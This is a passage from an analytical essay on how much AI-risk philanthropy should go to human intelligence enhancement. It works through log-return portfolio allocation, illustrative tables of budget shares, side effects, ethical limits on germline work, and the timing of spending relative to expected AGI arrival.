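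The benefit of 0.4 points disappears if each lost year raises the risk by about 1.6 points. That seems high for the late 2050s. At that rate, 30 years of ordinary safety work would have lowered the risk by almost 50 points, and later work will probably lower it less than earlier work did. Faster AI research would therefore probably reduce the benefit without cancelling it, unless the benefit was already close to 0.1 points. The harm would be larger if enhanced people would never have existed without the donor, because the donor would be responsible for all the acceleration.

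Damage to the reputation of AI safety could matter more, because it would not depend on enhanced people arriving in time. If doubling AI safety work would lower the risk by 4 points, as assumed in the previous section, permanently losing 7% of the work would raise the risk by 0.4 points, and losing about 2% would raise it by 0.1 points.

The same comparison is less favourable for Tallinn's planned grant round, which might lower the risk by 0.006 to 0.012 points. Losing three to six people from a field of 3,000 would cancel that. Nobody has measured whether enhancement drives anyone away from AI safety. Magazines have already linked the two subjects, so one more small grant may add little to the damage. A donor could still reduce the risk of driving people away by making such grants through an organisation that does not also fund AI safety, as long as nobody hides the connection.

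The prospect of enhancement might weaken the motive for building AGI. If that lowered the risk by even 0.1 points in every future, the middle case's benefit would rise by a quarter. But an estimate that includes this effect should also include the possibility that AI companies will hurry in response.

### Objections that limit what a donor can fund

In the formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. But many people believe that a doctor must not expose a child to serious danger in an experiment for other people's benefit, however many people might gain. For a donor who shares that belief, a larger value of pg would not justify a dangerous birth.

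Benson-Tilsen accepts a similar limit. He argues that germline enhancement needs to be good for families even if AI poses no danger, and he is wary of using humanity's survival to excuse a practice that would otherwise be wrong. He also says the field should stop if it faces a serious, fairly likely harm that it can't address.

Children born from germline enhancement cannot consent to it. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many choices for their children, and he wants clinics to ask enhanced children later whether they feel wronged. Their answers would help later families but could not undo an injury to the first children. The consent objection does not apply to research on adult volunteers or to independent checks of genetic scores, so a donor who rejects germline enhancement could still fund both.

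Laws also limit which grants a donor can make, even if the donor disagrees with those laws. A donor can support animal experiments while campaigning to change a ban, but should assume the ban may last. A ban or stricter safety rule that delays the first births by five years would eliminate the entire five-year head start.

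## What share of a budget follows

Under moderate assumptions, about 3% of all spending on reducing AI risk should go to human intelligence enhancement. The share falls below 0.1% under pessimistic assumptions and rises to 23% under optimistic ones. A small donor should look for the field where total spending falls furthest short of the ideal, rather than split their own money in these proportions.

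### Why not give everything to the best field

People spread their own savings across several investments because losing half the money would hurt more than gaining the same amount would please them. A donor trying to prevent a catastrophe has no such reason, since one percentage point off the risk is worth the same whether it comes from enhancement or from AI safety research. If every dollar in a field did as much good as the one before, the donor should give everything to the field with the highest expected return, even if work in that field would probably fail.

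But returns diminish, so once most of the good projects in the most promising field have funding, the next dollar may do more good in a less promising field that has barely begun.

The earlier comparison of the third person with the 3,000th assumed that every doubling of a field does equal good. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a reason to assume this when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution seems equally likely to cost $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, raising spending from $1 million to $10 million adds as much to the chance of success as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion. The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total the field will receive.

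In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt extends this to whole areas of research, calling it a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, as a good first approximation. Cotton-Barratt's theoretical argument is about areas with many different problems, which describes AI safety better than germline enhancement, where much depends on one problem, growing healthy eggs or sperm.

### Deriving the rule

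Suppose that spending x_i on field i produces a benefit of a_i ln(x_i), where a_i measures how strongly the field responds to money. A funder with a budget B wants to make the total benefit as large as possible:

a_1 ln(x_1) + a_2 ln(x_2) + … + a_n ln(x_n)

An extra dollar in field i adds a_i / x_i. If that were higher in one field than in another, the funder could do better by moving a dollar across, so at the best division it must be the same in every field. Call this common value k:

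a_i / x_i = k, so x_i = a_i / k

The amounts have to add up to B, which means that k is the sum of all the a_i divided by B. Putting this back in gives each field's share:

x_i / B = a_i / (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n)

For enhancement, this share is its portfolio weight. The size of the budget makes no difference to it.

Doubling spending on a field adds a_i × ln 2, or about 0.7 a_i, so a funder can compare fields by what a doubling would achieve in each. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* splits a_i into the importance of the problem and its tractability, which is how far extra resources help to solve it.

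Enhancement's share of the budget should depend on how much the spending would change, as well as on the probability of a hedge world. A 3% chance of needing enhancement therefore doesn't by itself justify giving it 3% of the budget. If enhanced people would start work in 2063 whatever anyone spent, the right share would be zero, even though the chance of needing them would still be 3%.

Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of AI safety for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses a shortcut that carries this risk. He supposes a 20% chance that AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals. Work on that problem gets far less than 20% as much funding as AI safety, so he concludes that an extra dollar probably does more good there. This is a reasonable first check for neglect, but it ignores how much of the problem money can solve.

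### An example with one thirtieth

The figures in this example are illustrative. The earlier assumption was that doubling all AI safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a baseline of a 10% chance that doubling the resources solves a problem. If AI poses a 40% risk of catastrophe, a 10% chance of solving the problem lowers that risk by 4 points, so the assumption is at least consistent with this baseline.

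For enhancement, the start-or-wait example supposed that $10 million a year would bring enhanced people forward by five years, and $50 million a year by ten. Going from $10 million to $50 million takes 2.3 doublings, so each doubling saves about 2.2 years. In the middle case, that lowers the risk by about 0.14 points. The share is then:

0.14 / (0.14 + 4) ≈ 1/30

The table repeats the calculation for the other cases and for different views of AI safety. The second row is for a donor who accepts the middle case but expects enhanced people to need a long time to solve alignment.

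| Case | Points gained by doubling enhancement spending | Share if doubling AI safety gains 1 point | Share if it gains 4 points | Share if it gains 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0025 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| Middle, slow research | 0.035 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Middle | 0.138 | 12% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| High | 1.18 | 54% | 23% | 13% |

In the 4-point column, the middle and high shares are close to the probabilities of a hedge world in those cases, 3% and 25%, but only by coincidence. A donor who thinks that doubling AI safety would gain only 1 point should give enhancement 12% in the middle case, although the probability of a hedge world is still 3%.

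A donor who is unsure which case is right should average the gains across the cases rather than pick the most likely one. If the low and middle cases each have a 45% chance of being right and the high case has a 10% chance, the average gain from a doubling is 0.18 points and the share is 4.3%. About two thirds of that gain comes from the high case, in which almost everything goes right with the biology and AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving each year. Much of the disagreement about the right share is therefore about whether the high case has a 10% or a 1% chance of being right.

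The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish, as Cotton-Barratt warns. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that doubling a year's research spending speeds up progress by 23%, whatever the starting level, so returns diminish more slowly than on a logarithmic curve. Suppose that, at equal budgets, the next dollar would do one twenty-ninth as much good in enhancement as in AI safety. Enhancement would then get 3.3% of the money under the logarithmic curve and 0.8% under Cook and Corlouer's.

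### Projects that are too small to work

The logarithmic curve makes no sense for very small sums. If each doubling saves 2.2 years and $10 million a year saves five, spending must exceed about $2 million a year to save any time. The planned enhancement round is $2–4 million, so on this curve the field is only just large enough to start saving time, and only if somebody repeats the round every year.

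An essay for the Global Priorities Project describes how such a threshold can arise. A project may combine a task of unknown difficulty with a routine task of known cost. The project cannot succeed until someone has paid for the routine task, so any smaller sum achieves nothing. Looking after a colony of monkeys until they have young of their own is one such routine task.

Similarly, in Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as a funder becomes better prepared for AGI. When they gave the funder a tenth of the money, the best plan was to save until it could reach the steep part. This is a reason to fund one complete enhancement study rather than a third of each of three.

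There may also be too few people to fund. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still calls for generalists to investigate and map possible approaches. Benson-Tilsen says in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* that he probably won't recommend a project unless he has spoken to the applicant. This is sensible for a new field, but it limits how many grants he can judge. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he distinguishes rich donors, who could support existing projects, from extremely rich ones, who could pay to start new ones. If the ideal sum is $30 million a year and good proposals add up to $5 million, a funder should give the $5 million and pay a few people to design the next projects.

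Side effects also lower the share. If they cancel half the benefit, the middle share falls from 3.3% to 1.7%. But some harms may not grow with the size of the grant. For example, a well-known AI safety funder's first enhancement grant might put some people off AI safety, while further grants put off hardly anyone else. The funder should then either make no enhancement grants or give enough for the benefits to outweigh the damage. A token grant would be worse than either, because it would do most of the damage and bring little benefit.

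### What a small donor should do

The rule describes how all funders together should divide their money. Suppose they spend $1 billion a year, and enhancement should get $33 million of it but gets only $3 million. A donor with $5 million a year who copied the ideal division would give enhancement $165,000. Giving enhancement the full $5 million would do more good, because the field would still be well below its ideal size. If enhancement already had $33 million, the same donor would have no special reason to give it anything.

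For a donor with $100,000, even finding out which field has the largest gap may take more work than the donation justifies. *concave and convex altruism* gives this as a reason for donor lotteries, in which many people pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where all of it goes. The winner controls enough money to justify weeks of research, and each donor's money does the same expected amount of good as before, or more if the research is useful.

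Enhancement may not be the most neglected area. Dickens estimates that work on getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures receives less than a tenth of what safety research does. He cites another estimate that researchers on AI governance outnumber advocates by three to one. He would like more people to draft laws and talk to policymakers. Advocacy can produce results within a few years, so a donor who expects AGI soon has good reason to consider it first.

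### When every funder picks the same field

Benson-Tilsen blames enhancement's small budget partly on donors who each give everything to the field they think matters most. He adds in the *FAQ* that nobody keeps a complete record of where the money goes, so these donors don't notice the gap they leave. He says this would be a collective mistake even if AGI is coming soon.

Suppose 100 donors have $1 million each, enhancement already has $1 million, and the one-in-thirty example is right. Each donor correctly decides that AI safety is the more important field, and all 100 choose it. The last million raises AI safety spending by about 1% but would have doubled enhancement spending. Under the rule, the hundredth donor would have done more than twice as much good by choosing enhancement.

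The donors were right about which field matters more, but they compared the fields as a whole instead of comparing what the next million dollars would do in each. Telling everyone about the gap could cause the opposite mistake. If all 100 donors switched to enhancement, it would end up with $101 million and AI safety with nothing. Donors need to know both what others have already given and what they plan to give.

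Low spending can also mean that informed people looked at a field and decided against funding it. Benson-Tilsen replies that enhancement is somewhat taboo, though less than many people think, and that the taboo has left some easy ways to build the field untried. A taboo could keep money away from good projects. But it is also a sign of reputational harm, which a donor has to weigh against the benefits, so the taboo alone doesn't show that the field deserves more money.

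### Automated safety research may be worth more

The strongest competing use of the money is automated safety research, which underlies AI-assisted alignment. Even someone who thinks it will probably fail might prefer to fund it, because success could come before AGI arrives and would give humanity a vast number of capable researchers, while enhancement would produce a few exceptional people decades from now.

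This argument supports giving automated research a much larger share than enhancement, but AI developers already have strong reasons to fund automated research themselves. Suppose automated research receives $500 million a year and enhancement receives $3 million, and that doubling the funding would lower the risk by 2 points for automated research and 0.14 points for enhancement. An extra $1 million a year would then lower the risk by about 0.006 points if spent on automated research and about 0.057 points, or ten times as much, if spent on enhancement. Enhancement would lose this advantage once it received about $35 million a year.

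But a donor can fund the parts of automated research that companies wouldn't pay for. Suppose that independent methods for checking an AI system's alignment work receive $5 million a year, and that doubling this would lower the risk by half a point. An extra $1 million would then lower the risk by about 0.13 points, more than twice as much as the same amount spent on enhancement. Comparing neglected enhancement projects with all automated research, including its best-funded parts, therefore understates the value of donating to automated research.

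The two fields also affect each other, which the simple rule ignores. Enhancement is a fallback, so it is worth less if automated research becomes more likely to work. A single grant has only a small effect, but a funder who expects to make automated research very likely to succeed should spend less on enhancement than the rule implies.

Benson-Tilsen doubts the premise because he thinks alignment is too hard for anyone to solve quickly. If he is right, doubling AI safety work might gain only half a point, and enhancement's share in the middle case would be over 20%. But the same difficulty would make enhanced people less likely to succeed. If it cut their chance of making the difference from 25% to 5%, the share would fall back to about 5%.

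### Enhancement is expensive and indirect

Critics also object that the research is complex and slow, and that a long chain of steps has to succeed before it lowers the risk from AI.

The calculation already includes the cost, because the 2.2 years saved per doubling came from a programme costing tens of millions of dollars a year. It also includes many of the steps, since the middle case gives enhancement only a 25% chance of working and making the difference. Counting them again would be unfair. But the 25% is a guess, and people often forget steps when they estimate the probability of a long plan. A single overlooked step with a 50% chance of failing would reduce the middle share to 1.7%.

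A long chain also gives a funder more places to stop, so the objection is weaker against funding a first stage than against committing to the whole programme.

### Whether work for the distant future can wait

If AGI is 30 years away, many people will have time to work on its risks, but if it is five years away, only people working now can help. Current donors therefore seem to have more influence if AGI comes soon, and should perhaps leave preparing for a later arrival to later donors.

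Cotton-Barratt tried to measure this in 2015 by comparing safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The median estimate from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. But they expected later AI to attract ten times as much safety work before it arrived, and they thought current work would be 1.5 times as well targeted on early AI. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work would do about three times as much good if it was aimed at early AI.

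The answer changed when Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done today attracts more work in future. Only the amount of past work matters under that assumption, and the median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much as earlier AI. This gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 1.5 times as valuable. One person's estimates could also change which kind of work came out ahead.

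The estimates are old, and AGI now looks much closer. At the middle case's 7% a year, AGI is about 3.4 times as likely to arrive in the next 20 years as in the following 50. With that ratio and no other changes, one calculation favours work on early AI by a factor of 50 and the other by a factor of 10.

That argument is strong for most safety work, but much of it doesn't apply to enhancement. The 0.14 points already include the low probability of a late AGI, so subtracting for it again would be double counting. The argument also relies on later donors to do the work, but enhanced people need time to grow up. In the middle germline timeline, conception, birth and childhood take 21 years, so research and testing have to finish by 2042 for enhanced people to start work in 2063. Even a very large donation in 2045 would come too late to meet that date.

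In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord weighed working early on a future danger against waiting. He gives nearsightedness as the main reason to wait, because people working decades ahead can't see the danger clearly and may work on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. He thinks this could plausibly make specific research less than a tenth as valuable as it would be later. But he thinks early work can be especially valuable if it changes the direction of a whole effort, improves people's skills, or brings in more people and money. Work that must be done in a fixed order may also need an early start.

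Enhancement does fairly well by these tests. Ord says that general-purpose resources suffer less from nearsightedness, and very gifted people could work on whatever turned out to be the problem in 2063. Enhancement also has to happen in sequence. Ord was less certain about this consideration than the others because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, but a childhood takes much longer. Nearsightedness still applies to the biology, since a donor today might pay for a technique that a better one replaces in 2035.

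### Spending quickly and spending on the long term

Cook and Corlouer modeled how fast a single funder should spend its capital, dividing money each year between safety research, influence over AI developers, and savings. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%, while actual spending was at most 3%. The highest rate was for a funder who expected AGI around 2030 and thought safety was hard. For a funder who thought safety was hard but expected AGI around 2050, the best rate was 5% or 6%.

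They also considered a funder who expects AGI soon but thinks little can be done in that case, and so saves money for the less likely case that it comes late. In their model, this was usually the wrong choice. It could be right if success is unlikely now but would become much more likely after a level of preparation achievable within a few decades, the risk of other disasters is low, and influence over developers either stays affordable or doesn't matter much. The first condition is close to what supporters of enhancement believe, so the model does not rule out their plan. But it includes no project that takes 30 years to deliver, and funding such a project now is different from saving money to spend later.

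These results call for a lot of caution. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent only five minutes thinking about some of them. It largely ignores research by people the funder doesn't pay, which the authors expect to be its biggest weakness if AGI is far off. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes another model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year even if AGI is expected soon. Money that donors hold back for later may also not be there when they want it, since more than half of the wealth Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed within weeks of publication.

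Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether donors should concentrate on early AGI. It compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably do the most good by preparing for 2027. Donors should focus on a date closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two, and because they may later be able to hire AI systems as researchers. The paper adds that delaying work for the distant future sometimes has drawbacks.

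This is of limited help to enhancement, because even 2045 is too early for the middle germline timeline. Forethought also estimates that avoiding an AI takeover would be worth 1.6 to 1.9 times as much in the 2035 future as in the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more power by 2045. Applying that discount to enhancement would lower the middle share from 3.3% to about 2%. The two people who made the estimates say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, so a donor shouldn't rely on this adjustment much.

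### Is current spending too low?

The planned round would put $2–4 million into enhancement in 2026. How large a share that is depends on what counts as AI safety spending. Published grants total very roughly $100 million a year. If the field has 3,000 people and each costs as much as a member of Forethought's staff, the total is nearer $1 billion a year. The next table applies the shares from the 4-point column to both totals.

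| Case | Share for enhancement | Ideal amount out of $100 million a year | Ideal amount out of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.06% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Middle, slow research | 0.9% | $900,000 | $9 million |
| Middle | 3.3% | $3.3 million | $33 million |
| High | 23% | $23 million | $230 million |

The billion-dollar column fits the calculation better, because the 4 points were for doubling all AI safety work, including work that companies pay for. In that column, current spending is about a tenth of the ideal in the middle case and a third if the research is slow. But much of companies' safety work mainly improves products. A donor who thinks such work does little to prevent catastrophe should use a total closer to $100 million. With that total, current spending is about right in the middle case and a few times too high if the research is slow.

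In the low case, spending is too high by either measure. It is also too high for a donor who thinks side effects cancel the benefit or is almost certain AGI will arrive before 2040. In the high case, spending is far too low, although the field has too few teams for anyone to spend $230 million a year on it well.

For a donor near the middle case, putting 1–5% of the portfolio into enhancement seems defensible, with the upper end for someone who takes the high case seriously. A reasonable next step would be to raise total spending on enhancement towards $10 million a year as good proposals appear. That amount is close to the ideal for slow research in the billion-dollar column and matches the small programme in the start-or-wait example. Spending much more would make sense only if early results were good or governments agreed to a pause that looked likely to last.
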